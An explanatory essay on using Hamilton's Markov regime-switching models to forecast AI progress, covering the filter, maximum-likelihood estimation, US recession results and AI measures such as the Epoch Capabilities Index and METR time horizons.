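# Markov regime-switching models of AI progress

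## What a regime-switching model is and what it would forecast

A Markov regime-switching model is a statistical model for a quantity that grows at different speeds at different times. It has a small number of states, or regimes, each with its own average growth rate and amount of noise, and in every period there is some chance of switching to another state. The forecaster can't observe the state directly, so they use the growth figures to infer which state is probably in force. The economist James Hamilton gave the model its standard form in 1989, to describe how an economy moves between expansion and recession.

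Applied to AI, the model would assume that progress has a normal pace, which it sometimes departs from and can return to. Progress might stall even while money, chips and staff keep flowing, it might lose some of those inputs to a war, a supply cut or a financial crisis, or it might run fast for a while. Three other accounts compete with this one. Sudden changes could be one-off jumps that don't change the pace, they could be lasting breaks after which the old pace never returns, or there could be no sudden changes, only a smoothly accelerating curve with noise around it.

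### Levels, growth rates and three measures of AI progress

The level of a series is its value at a given date. Its growth rate is the change in that level per month, quarter or year. The two can look very different, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, builds the index by combining scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale of general capability. The method comes from educational testing, where pupils who sat different exams still need comparable marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same numerical scale, so a model scores higher by doing better on harder tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

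In Epoch AI's record, GPT-5 scores 150.00 in August 2025, GPT-5 Pro 150.29 in October and GPT-5.2 Pro 155.07 in December. Scores rose throughout, but the growth rate went from about 0.15 points a month to more than 2. The two months of near-zero growth are very weak evidence of a slow regime, because the uncertainty interval around GPT-5 Pro's score runs from 148.9 to 152.5, about twelve times as wide as its gain over GPT-5.

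The second measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success probability against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, and METR puts GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, which is typically several times less than a person would need.

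Time horizons grow by multiplication, so people draw their trends on a log scale. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. At that rate, a horizon of 1 hour becomes 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two. On an ordinary graph, the first year would lie almost flat along the bottom, and a pause during that year would be nearly invisible. On a log scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so steady doubling makes a straight line, the slope is the growth rate, and a pause shows up as a flat stretch whenever it happens.

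Taking logs does not make every step equally hard, though. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between roughly 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. A burst of growth in that range could come from the measurement scale rather than from a fast state. METR also warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which added far longer and more open-ended tasks.

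The third measure, pretraining loss, is how badly a base model (a model after its first stage of training, on predicting text) predicts text it has not seen. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, then averaging the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The loss falls as prediction improves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own record of this loss on a fixed sample of its code and proposed the measure as a common yardstick for AI developers. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives approximate values from that record of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to a typical probability of about 37% and 40% on the correct next fragment. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting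 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss on this sample has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

Loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) adds that scores from different model families are hard to compare. He also notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved mainly through later training. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have concluded that progress had stalled for years while the ECI was climbing. Any claim about which state AI progress is in should therefore specify the measure used.

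### Forecasts as distributions

To avoid working with these different scales, we can express growth in an illustrative unit, the amount a measure gains in a normal three months. Growth of 1 is then a normal quarter, and growth of 0.2 is a quarter with a fifth of the usual gain.

A forecast distribution gives the possible outcomes at a future date and their probabilities. Forecast dispersion is the spread of that distribution. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose two forecasters both expect 8 units of progress over the next two years, but one gives even odds to 7 and 9 while the other gives even odds to 4 and 12. The dispersion is 1 for the first forecast and 4 for the second, so a government or company planning on the second has to prepare for two quite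 different outcomes. Dispersion normally grows as forecasts extend further into the future, so a dispersion figure is hard to interpret without its time horizon.

### Markov chains and hidden states

Take a town where each day is either dry or rainy, with these illustrative chances for the next day:

| Today | Tomorrow dry | Tomorrow rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rainy | 0.4 | 0.6 |

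This is a Markov chain, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. Tomorrow's chances depend only on today's state, so after ten rainy days in a row the chance of an eleventh is still 0.6. The four numbers in the table are transition probabilities.

These probabilities also determine how long each kind of weather tends to last. A rainy spell ends after exactly one day with probability 0.4, after two with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, after three with probability 0.144, and so on. The mean length is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 days, for rainy spells and 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 days, for dry spells. In general, a state that continues with probability p has a mean length of 1/(1 − p) periods. A state's tendency to continue is called its persistence.

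Knowing today's weather helps in forecasting tomorrow's, but it helps less for the day after and hardly at all for next month. If it is raining today, the chance of rain is 0.6 tomorrow, 0.44 in two days and about 0.38 in three. The chance approaches one third, the long-run share of rainy days (2.5 out of every 7.5).

Suppose the forecaster is now in a windowless cellar with a humidity gauge that shows "damp" on 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. Before looking at the gauge, the forecaster gives rain a probability of one third. A damp reading raises that to 0.6, because damp rainy days (0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3) are one and a half times as common as damp dry days (0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2). A second damp reading the next day raises it to about 0.7. In a regime-switching model, the growth figures are the gauge readings and the state is the weather, which is "hidden" because the forecaster has to infer it.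 The probability of being in a state now, given the data up to now, is called the filtered probability. Replying to a reader's comment on his blog post *Regimes in macroeconomics*, Hamilton wrote that the inference "never amounts to 100% certainty about anything".

### One bad half-year and four forecasts

Suppose AI progress has run at about 1 unit a quarter for eight quarters, which puts the level at 8. Two bad quarters follow, with growth of 0.3 and 0.1. The level is now 8.4 when the old trend would have brought it to 10. Where will it be after eight more quarters? (All the numbers are illustrative.)

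If the bad quarters were noise around a smooth curve, for example because developers happened to release little in those months, the curve never slowed. The series should catch up with it and reach 18, or more if the curve bends upwards. The two low points would lower a fitted curve a little, but the forecast would still be a rebound.

After a one-time downward jump of 1.6 units of progress, growth resumes at its old pace from the lower level, with no rebound. The forecast is 8.4 + 8 = 16.4, and the series stays 1.6 units below the old trend permanently.

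If the break lasts, the forecast uses only the new pace. At 0.2 a quarter, the level rises by 1.6 over eight quarters to 10.0, which the old trend would have reached two years earlier.

The regime-switching forecast requires transition probabilities. In this example, the stalled state has an average pace of 0.2 and a 0.75 probability of continuing from one quarter to the next, so it lasts 4 quarters on average. The normal state has a 0.95 probability of continuing, so it lasts 20 quarters on average. If the forecaster is sure that progress is stalled now, the same arithmetic as for the rain gives an average of about 3.2 stalled quarters among the next eight. Growth is normal in the other 4.8, and the expected level is about 13.9.

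| Account of the two bad quarters | Expected level after 8 more quarters | Expected pace by then |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around a smooth curve | 18 or more | 1 or more |
| A jump, now over | 16.4 | 1 |
| A lasting break | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| A stalled state that may last | 13.9 | about 0.83 |

The 13.9 is an average over quite different futures. With 17% probability, the stall ends at once and does not return within the two years, and the level reaches 16.4, the same as after a jump. With 10% probability, it lasts all eight quarters, and the level reaches 10.0, the same as after a break. Noise within each state would blur these figures. Because a stall can lead to the same levels as a jump or a break, the accounts are hard to tell apart while events are unfolding. Two more quarters at 0.2 would count against the jump and the smooth curve, but would fit a break and an unfinished stall equally well.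 A return to normal growth would count against the break, although it could always be explained as a second break.

Researchers already test most of these ideas on AI data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight candidate trends to several measures of capability: a straight line, a line with at most one bend, two separate lines that allow a jump and a change of slope at the same time, and five smoothly accelerating curves. None of the eight allows growth to return to an earlier pace.

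### What divides the accounts

Whether to add a regime-switching model to that list depends first on whether states recur. If AI progress never returns to an earlier pace, it has no "probability of going back to normal", and a sequence of breaks is a simpler description. Readers of Hamilton's blog post raised related points. Julian Silk asked how anyone could show that discrete regimes exist, as opposed to one framework that changes continuously. Steven Kopits objected that a recession is not a change of regime. He argued that expansion and recession belong to the same regime, as day and night belong to the same day, and that the regime changes only when a different constraint starts to limit growth. Applied to AI, his view would treat a brief stall as part of normal progress and reserve the term "regime change" for something like a lasting shift from a shortage of chips to a shortage of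 data.

Even if states do recur, forecasters have to estimate the transition probabilities from short records. In the illustrative example, one full cycle of normal and stalled growth takes six years (24 quarters) on average. The ECI series that Epoch AI used starts in March 2022 with GPT-3.5, so it covers less than five years.

The longer stalls tend to last, the wider the spread of forecasts should be. If progress stalls one sixth of the time, the model's long-run average pace is the same whether stalls last 4 quarters on average or 12. But short stalls tend to even out over a decade, whereas a single three-year stall can take up most of a five-year forecast. A forecaster who can't tell which version of the model is right therefore doesn't know how wide the forecast should be.

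## Hamilton's model: growth that alternates between hidden states

Economists disagree about whether a recession is a distinct kind of event. In *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, a survey of the field, Hamilton (2016) argues that it is, because forces quite unlike those behind ordinary growth occasionally take over, and the economy moves differently while they last. The sceptical view he rejects is that good and bad shocks hit an economy all the time and "recession" is just a name for an unlucky run of them, which would make the line between recession and expansion arbitrary.

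Hamilton attributes long-run growth to better technology, a growing workforce and more machinery. These improve faster in some years than in others, which easily explains a slow year. A fall in output is much harder to explain this way, because it would seem to require something like technology getting worse. *What's Real About the Business Cycle?* (Hamilton, 2005) quotes the economist Irving Fisher, who wrote in 1932 that the soil is no less fertile in a depression and the mines are not exhausted. *Does a recession matter?*, a post on Hamilton's blog Econbrowser, similarly argues that a recession does not shrink the population or destroy factories, but leaves some workers and machines idle. Hamilton explains recessions by a feedback that does not operate in normal times. For example, demand may drop in many industries at once, causing a sudden rise in unemployment that deepens the downturn.

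The argument carries over to AI fairly well. Researchers don't forget what they know when a war cuts off their supply of chips, so a quarter lost to a chip shortage differs from a quarter of unlucky research. The shortage is a separate cause of slow growth, and how long the slow growth lasts depends on it.

### Growth as a state's average plus noise

The simplest version of the model has one equation:

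yₜ = m(sₜ) + εₜ

Here yₜ is the growth the forecaster observes in quarter t, and sₜ is the hidden state in that quarter. State 1 is normal and state 2 is disrupted (for an economy, expansion and recession). The term m(sₜ) is the average growth in state sₜ, so it equals m₁ in a normal quarter and m₂ in a disrupted one. The noise εₜ is drawn each quarter from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, independently of the state and of earlier noise.

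The state follows a Markov chain. A normal quarter is followed by another normal quarter with probability p₁₁ and by a disrupted one with probability p₁₂ = 1 − p₁₁. A disrupted quarter is followed by another disrupted quarter with probability p₂₂ and by a normal one with probability p₂₁ = 1 − p₂₂. The model therefore has five parameters: m₁, m₂, σ, p₁₁ and p₂₂.

The transition probabilities are fixed, so a disruption's age doesn't affect its chance of ending, as with the rainy spells. That is a strong assumption, and Hamilton's survey covers versions that relax it by letting the probabilities depend on other data. The equation above slightly simplifies his original 1989 model, in which growth above or below the state's average in one quarter could affect growth in the next four.

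The running example applies the simple version to AI progress, with illustrative numbers and the same unit as before (1 is the gain of a normal quarter). Growth averages 1.0 in the normal state and 0.2 in the disrupted state. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in both states, so about two thirds of normal quarters fall between 0.7 and 1.3. The normal state ends with probability 1/72 each quarter, so it lasts 18 years on average. The disrupted state ends with probability 1/8 each quarter, so it lasts two years on average. A full cycle averages 80 quarters, 8 of them disrupted, so progress is disrupted 10% of the time. These disruptions are much rarer than the stalls in the earlier example of one bad half-year, and they last twice as long.

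### Working out the state from the growth figures

Hamilton's method for inferring the state is called the filter. Each quarter, the forecaster first predicts the probability of each state before the new growth figure arrives, then weights each probability by how likely the figure would be in that state, and finally rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The forecaster in the cellar reasoned the same way from the humidity gauge, except that the gauge showed only damp or dry, whereas a growth figure can take any value.

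Suppose the forecaster in the illustrative example has no recent information and starts from the long-run share, a 10% chance of disruption. The new growth figure is 0.3. For a disrupted quarter that is ordinary, only a third of a standard deviation above the average. For a normal quarter it is very low, 2.3 standard deviations below the average. To turn this into a weight, the forecaster reads off the height of each state's bell curve at 0.3, using the formula

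height = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(y − m)²/(2σ²))

This gives 1.258 for the disrupted state and 0.087 for the normal state, so a figure of 0.3 is about 14 times as likely in a disrupted quarter as in a normal one.

We then multiply each height by the predicted probability of its state. For disruption that is 0.1 × 1.258 = 0.1258, and for normal growth it is 0.9 × 0.0874 = 0.0787. The two add up to 0.2045, and disruption accounts for 0.1258 of that, so one bad figure has raised the probability of disruption from 10% to about 62%. It isn't higher because disruptions are rare to begin with.

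For the next quarter, the forecaster first allows for the chance that the state has changed. A disruption continues with probability 7/8 and a normal spell turns into a disruption with probability 1/72, so the predicted probability of a disruption is 0.615 × 7/8 + 0.385 × 1/72, or about 54%. If growth is 0.3 again, the same weighing and rescaling raises this to 94%. The table adds a third quarter in which growth returns to 1.0.

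| Quarter (illustrative) | Predicted chance of disruption | Growth figure | Chance of disruption after the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3 | 62% |
| 2 | 54% | 0.3 | 94% |
| 3 | 83% | 1.0 | 12% |

These swings are large because the two averages are 0.8 apart and the noise is only 0.3. With noise of 0.6, the same two readings of 0.3 would raise the probability of disruption from 10% to 18% and then to 28%, and the forecaster would still think progress was probably normal. Measurement error therefore matters a great deal. With a measure as poor as the ECI was for the small step from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, the filter's estimate of that probability would hardly change.

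A single quarter's GDP growth is also usually weak evidence of whether the economy is in recession, as Hamilton points out in *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index*. GDP grew in at least a third of the postwar quarters officially classed as recessions, and it fell in ten quarters officially classed as expansions. Earlier quarters make up for much of this noise because recessions tend to persist. After a quarter of −10% growth, a forecaster would be almost certain that the economy was in recession. Recessions continue from one quarter to the next about 75% of the time, so the forecaster would put the probability of recession in the next quarter at about 75% before seeing its GDP figure. A middling figure would then indicate recession, although the same figure after a string of good quarters would not.

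### Choosing the five numbers

The filter needs values for the five parameters, and its output can be used to estimate them. The total that the forecaster divided by when rescaling, 0.2045 in the first quarter of the example, measures how likely the observed figure was under the model. Multiplying these totals across all quarters gives the likelihood of the whole series (in practice, one adds their logarithms). Maximum-likelihood estimation chooses the parameter values that maximize this likelihood.

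The two bad quarters in the illustrative example show how the method detects persistence. Their totals are 0.2045 and 0.7238, which multiply to 0.148. In a model where disruptions also make up 10% of quarters but occur independently, the predicted chance of disruption is 10% every quarter, so both totals are 0.2045 and their product is 0.042. The pair of readings is therefore about three and a half times as likely under the model with persistent disruptions. Two quarters are far too few to estimate persistence, but over a long record such ratios multiply and determine the estimate of p₂₂.

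A computer has to search for the best parameter values because no formula gives them directly. One common method, the EM algorithm, alternates between two calculations. Starting from an initial guess at the parameters, the computer calculates the probability of each state in each quarter. It then re-estimates the parameters, using those probabilities as weights. A quarter with a 70% chance of having been disrupted counts 0.7 towards the average growth of the disrupted state and 0.3 towards that of the normal state. The new p₂₂ is the expected number of moves from disruption to disruption, divided by the expected number of disrupted quarters, not counting the last quarter in the data. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged.

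The search can get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes the fit worse but some quite different set of values would fit better. In his survey, Hamilton recommends starting from many different guesses and checking that they lead to the same answer, which matters for his own best-known result.

### Looking back and looking ahead

The filter uses only the data available at the time. Later figures are also evidence about earlier quarters, because states persist. If the economy is clearly in recession now, it was probably in recession last quarter. A smoothed probability is the probability of a past state given both the data available at the time and later data. In the illustrative example, the forecaster gave the first quarter a 62% chance of being disrupted when its figure came in. After the second reading of 0.3, the smoothed probability that the first quarter was disrupted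 is 94%.

Forecasting works in the other direction. Suppose one forecaster is certain that the state is normal today and another is certain that it is disrupted. For next quarter, the first gives the normal state a probability of p₁₁ and the second gives it 1 − p₂₂. The gap between them has shrunk from 1 to p₁₁ + p₂₂ − 1, a number that Hamilton calls φ, and each further quarter multiplies it by φ again. Expected growth k quarters ahead is therefore

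expected growth = μ + φᵏ × (average growth expected of the current state − μ)

where μ is the long-run average over both states. In the dry and rainy town φ was 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, which is why today's weather was nearly useless for forecasting after a few days.

In the AI example, φ is 71/72 + 7/8 − 1, or about 0.86, and μ is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 (both illustrative). A forecaster who has just seen two readings of 0.3 and puts the chance of disruption at 94% expects growth of 0.34 next quarter, 0.55 in a year and 0.72 in two years. The gap between expected growth and μ halves about every 4.6 quarters. Over the two years, this forecaster expects about 4.4 units of progress, compared with 7.7 for a forecaster who was sure that progress was normal.

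The 0.72 is an average over quite different futures, like the forecast for the stall in the earlier example, and neither state has that growth rate.

In Hamilton's model, expected growth next quarter always lies between 0.30 and 0.99, however extreme the latest figure was, because the probability of disruption can't go below 0 or above 1. In an ordinary linear forecast, by contrast, a figure twice as far below average lowers the prediction twice as much. After a quarter of −2, a forecaster using Hamilton's model would be certain of a disruption and would still predict 0.30. That is sensible if the figure came from a disrupted quarter that also had bad luck. If it came from a third, much worse state that the model leaves out, the forecast will be far too high.

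### The model applied to US output

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, fitted the model to postwar growth in real gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP. He did not give the model the dates of recessions, but the two states it estimated resembled expansion and recession. Growth was positive in one and negative in the other, and the economy repeatedly returned to both. Hamilton suggested that the model could be used to define recessions objectively.

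He also found that a typical recession leaves GNP permanently about 3% lower. In his estimates, output grew by 1.16% a quarter in expansions and shrank by 0.36% in recessions, a gap of 1.52 percentage points, and φ was 0.66. Learning that the economy is in recession rather than expansion therefore lowers expected growth by 1.52 × 0.66 points next quarter, by 1.52 × 0.66² the quarter after, and so on. These reductions add up to 1.52 × 0.66/0.34, or about 3%. The loss is permanent because growth in the model returns to its normal pace after a recession but doesn't exceed it, so output never catches up. The same sum for the illustrative AI example is about 5 units, more than a year of normal progress.

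The 1989 estimates turned out to be fragile. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, fitted the same model to revised GNP figures for the same years, 1952 to 1984. He got close to Hamilton's estimates only from particular starting guesses, and two other sets of parameter values fitted the data slightly better. In both, the bad state was a quarterly fall in GNP of roughly 1.6% or 2.1% that seldom or never continued into the next quarter. When Boldin extended the data by two years, to 1986, the likelihood no longer had a peak near Hamilton's estimates. He had more success with three states (recession, normal expansion and rapid growth), especially when he required each to last more than one quarter.

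The simpler version, without the effects of the previous four quarters, has done better. Hamilton's survey compares two sets of numbers for 1947 to 2004. One comes from the official recession dates, which a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides. The other comes from maximum likelihood on the GDP figures alone.

| | Using NBER dates | Using GDP alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in expansions (% a year) | 4.5 | 4.62 |
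| Average growth in recessions (% a year) | −1.2 | −0.48 |
| Standard deviation of growth within a state | 3.5 | 3.34 |
| Chance that an expansion continues next quarter | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Chance that a recession continues next quarter | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Hamilton calls the two columns very similar, and they are for growth in expansions and for the noise. But the estimated probabilities that an expansion continues into the next quarter, 0.95 and 0.92, imply average expansions of 20 and 12.5 quarters. The estimated lengths differ this much even with 57 years of data because, when a state is very persistent, a small error in its transition probability becomes a large error in its expected length.

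A harder test for the model is to recognise a recession soon enough to be useful. GDP figures are heavily revised, so a model that does well on today's figures for the 1970s might have failed on those available at the time. In work published in 2006, Marcelle Chauvet and Hamilton used the figures as the government had first reported them. For each quarter from 1967 to 2004, they estimated the parameters from the data then available and calculated the probability that the previous quarter had been in recession. They waited the extra quarter because one more GDP figure makes the inference much more reliable. They declared a recession once the probability rose above 67% and declared the recession over once the probability fell below 33%, using all the data up to that point to choose the start and end dates.

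Hamilton has published the resulting index on Econbrowser since 2005, so the table shows actual announcements for the last two recessions and reconstructions for the first six.

| Recession, as dated by the rule | Start announced | End announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 Q2 to 1970 Q4 | May 1970 | August 1971 |
| 1973 Q4 to 1975 Q1 | May 1974 | February 1976 |
| 1979 Q2 to 1980 Q2 | November 1979 | May 1981 |
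| 1981 Q2 to 1982 Q4 | February 1982 | August 1983 |
| 1989 Q4 to 1991 Q4 | February 1991 | February 1993 |
| 2001 Q1 to 2001 Q3 | February 2002 | August 2002 |
| 2007 Q4 to 2009 Q2 | January 2009 | April 2010 |
| 2020 Q1 to 2020 Q2 | July 2020 | January 2021 |

All eight recessions that the rule identified correspond to official ones, an impressive record for a model with five parameters and one data series. The dates are less exact. The rule has the recession of the early 1990s lasting more than two years, while the NBER dates it from July 1990 to March 1991. The announcements came roughly six to sixteen months after the start of the quarter in which the rule dates the recession's beginning, and those for 2001 and 2020 came after the recessions had ended. The NBER committee is sometimes slower. It announced the end of the 2001 recession in July 2003, eleven months later than the rule would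 have.

The pandemic exposed a different weakness. GDP fell so sharply in the second quarter of 2020 that including that quarter badly distorts the maximum-likelihood estimates. Hamilton considered adding a third state for it, but instead stopped re-estimating the parameters and has kept them fixed since. A short AI record with one large shock would raise the same problem, and researchers would not have decades of earlier estimates to fall back on.

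The index can stay low when growth is merely slow. In the second quarter of 2026, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5%, about half its historical average, after two other slow quarters. *GDP continues modest growth* (Hamilton, 2026) put the index at only 7.0%. With Hamilton's fixed parameters, growth of about 1.2% a year fits both states equally well. A reading of 1.5% therefore favours expansion very slightly, and the index is lower still because expansions tend to persist.

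### Are recessions only labels for bad draws?

Hamilton set out to answer the sceptical view, standard for much of the twentieth century, that the economy has no separate states. On this view, small random shocks hit the economy all the time, and their lingering effects overlap to produce long swings that look like cycles. *Are Business Cycles All Alike?* (Blanchard and Watson, 1986) traces the idea to work by Ragnar Frisch and Eugen Slutsky in the 1930s. An article from the Philadelphia Fed (2020) defends it with a model in which purely random events, interacting with economic forces, produce something resembling US business cycles. The article also shows how badly forecasters do at turning points. When the 2001 recession began, the median forecaster in a long-running survey expected growth of 2.5% over the next year, but output barely grew.

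Failed forecasts aren't evidence for either view, however. The start of a recession is just as unpredictable in Hamilton's model, because an expansion has the same small chance of ending every quarter, whatever has happened before. The two views differ over what happens once a downturn has begun. If shocks are as likely to be good as bad, and the economy responds to both in the same way, then a chart of the data turned upside down should look much like the original.

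US unemployment rises quickly in recessions and falls slowly afterwards. In his 2005 paper, Hamilton tested whether this asymmetry was real. He fitted a linear model to monthly unemployment from 1948 to 2004, in which each month's rate depends on the previous two months' rates and a random shock. To be fair to the sceptics, he allowed very large shocks to occur more often than they would under a bell curve. He then used the fitted model to generate an artificial history. It had the same average, variance and month-to-month correlation as the real one, but Hamilton could find no obvious recessions in it. Any rule for labelling recessions in it would have been arbitrary, because nothing in the process that generated the data would have corresponded to the rule.

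Next he let the model switch between a normal state, a mild recession and a severe recession. The fit improved by far more than the six extra parameters could explain. A formal test for switching gave a statistic of 26.02, above the 4.01 needed to reject the linear model at the 5% level. The estimates also show how much faster unemployment rises than it falls. In the normal state, unemployment that starts at 6% falls by only 0.6 points in a year, but in a mild recession it climbs from 3% to 5.4% in the same time.

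This is strong evidence against a linear model with constant noise, but weaker evidence for separate states. A model in which unemployment speeds up as it rises, without any switch between states, would also be lopsided, and Hamilton did not test his model against one of that kind. The artificial history was also a single simulation, which he judged by eye. Boldin's results for output are easier to reconcile with the sceptics' view, because two of the best-fitting versions of the 1989 model describe isolated terrible quarters, which are close to what a sceptic would call bad draws.

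Hamilton can point to a repeated pattern. Unemployment rose quickly in each of the ten recessions between 1948 and 2004, although the recessions differed in length and came at irregular intervals.

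## Normal, disrupted and recovery states for AI progress

In Hamilton's two-state model, growth returns straight to its normal pace when a recession ends, so output never makes up the loss (about 3% of GNP in his estimates). AI progress may not follow this pattern. If a war cut off the supply of chips for two years, researchers might develop better methods in the meantime and then advance unusually fast once chips arrived. Or they might return to half-built data centres and scattered teams, and advance slowly for a while. A two-state model rules out both outcomes, but adding a third state, recovery, allows for either because its average pace can be above, at or below normal.

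The states follow a fixed order, from normal to disrupted to recovery and back to normal. In the running example, the normal state lasts 72 quarters on average and the disrupted state 8. Suppose recovery lasts 4 quarters on average, with growth of 1.4. The table shows the matrix of transition probabilities (all numbers are illustrative).

| State this quarter | Average growth | Normal next quarter | Disrupted next quarter | Recovery next quarter |
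|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 71/72 | 1/72 | 0 |
| Disrupted | 0.2 | 0 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Recovery | 1.4 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

Each row adds up to 1, so a three-state matrix normally has six numbers to estimate, two per row. The zeros cut this to three, one for the probability of leaving each state. A more realistic version would let a new disruption interrupt a recovery, which adds a fourth.

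To forecast several quarters ahead, a forecaster applies the matrix once for each quarter. If they are certain that progress is disrupted today, they would put the chances a year from now at 59% for disruption, 27% for recovery and 14% for normal progress. Over two years they would expect about 5.1 units of progress, compared with 4.2 without the recovery state.

Three states are enough if only a loss of inputs interrupts normal progress. A stalled state is necessary if measured progress sometimes slows while inputs keep growing, as progress in OpenAI's pretraining loss did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A fast state is necessary if progress sometimes runs well above normal for several quarters without a prior disruption, then slows to its old pace. Growth might average 1.4 in both the fast and recovery states, but a recovery makes up for lost progress, while a fast spell puts AI ahead of its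 old trend. If progress enters the fast and stalled states only from the normal state and always returns to it, each adds two transition probabilities, for a total of seven across the five states. There would be 20 if every move were possible.

### Telling a stall from a disruption

Capability scores are nearly useless for distinguishing a stall from a disruption, so the forecaster also has to look at the inputs. For example, if growth averages 0.2 in both states, a reading of 0.3 is equally likely in either.

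| State | Money, chips and staff | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Growing as usual | Growing as usual |
| Fast | Growing as usual or faster | Growing well above the usual pace |
| Stalled | Growing as usual | Growing slowly |
| Disrupted | Cut, or growing much more slowly | Growing slowly, perhaps after a delay |
| Recovery | Returning | Growing above, at or below the usual pace |

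Hamilton explains in his survey that his filter works with several series at once. Suppose the forecaster adds an index of inputs, scaled so that 1 is a normal quarter's growth. The index averages 1.0 in a stall and 0.2 in a disruption, with noise of 0.3 (illustrative numbers again). By the same calculation as before, a reading of 0.3 is about 14 times as likely in a disruption as in a stall. One quarter of input data would therefore nearly settle whether this is a stall or a disruption, which might remain unclear after years of capability scores.

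The inputs don't all move at the same time, however. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the largest data centres, which draw a gigawatt of power, take about two years to build. After a financial crisis, developers might finish the centres they had already paid for, so computing capacity could keep growing for a year or more after new orders collapsed. Spending and chip orders would therefore give an earlier warning than installed capacity, and capability scores would probably respond last.

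None of the main input series showed a disruption in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the compute (computing power) used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. That long-run trend could hide a bad quarter, but more recent figures also show growth. In the three months to September 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. The company's compute spending was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

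AI progress can slow sharply even while inputs are still growing. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that METR's time horizon and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Using a model in which spending on compute also leads to better algorithms, they derive that the time horizon's growth must be proportional to compute growth. If compute growth slows as OpenAI projects for itself, an AI system that completes one-month tasks 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

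Growth here means growth on a log scale. If training compute doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, time horizons would grow at about 43% of their normal pace (ln 2 ÷ ln 5). The disrupted pace of 0.2 in the running example would correspond to compute that still grew by about 38% a year, so an observer who looked only for falling investment would miss the disruption.

By the same rule, rapid recoveries look difficult. For time horizons to grow at 1.4 times the normal pace, compute would have to grow about 9.5-fold in a year. Developers could achieve that if they had a stockpile of unused chips, but probably not if the disruption had stopped factories from making chips.

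### What could start a disruption

A chip shortage limits how fast AI companies can expand, but it would count as a disruption only if growth in deliveries to them fell far below its usual pace. In July 2026, *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reported a warning from Inventec, a large maker of server motherboards, that widening gaps in component supply could reduce its shipments. In September, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reported that the world's capacity to produce Nvidia's chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue had still risen 106% in a year, to $96.2 billion.

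Companies or governments could also slow AI down on purpose. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said the world did not yet have the tools to do this and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Four days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that putting this into practice was harder. On 29 September, six US companies signed a White House accord, but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments to safety practices.

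These announcements made a disruption more likely but did not start one. Anthropic's spending figure covers a quarter that ended the day after the accord, so it doesn't show that the companies ignored the announcements. The total stock of chips would also be a poor guide to a deliberate slowdown, because a company could keep buying chips and use them to serve customers. The compute used to train new frontier models would be a better guide.

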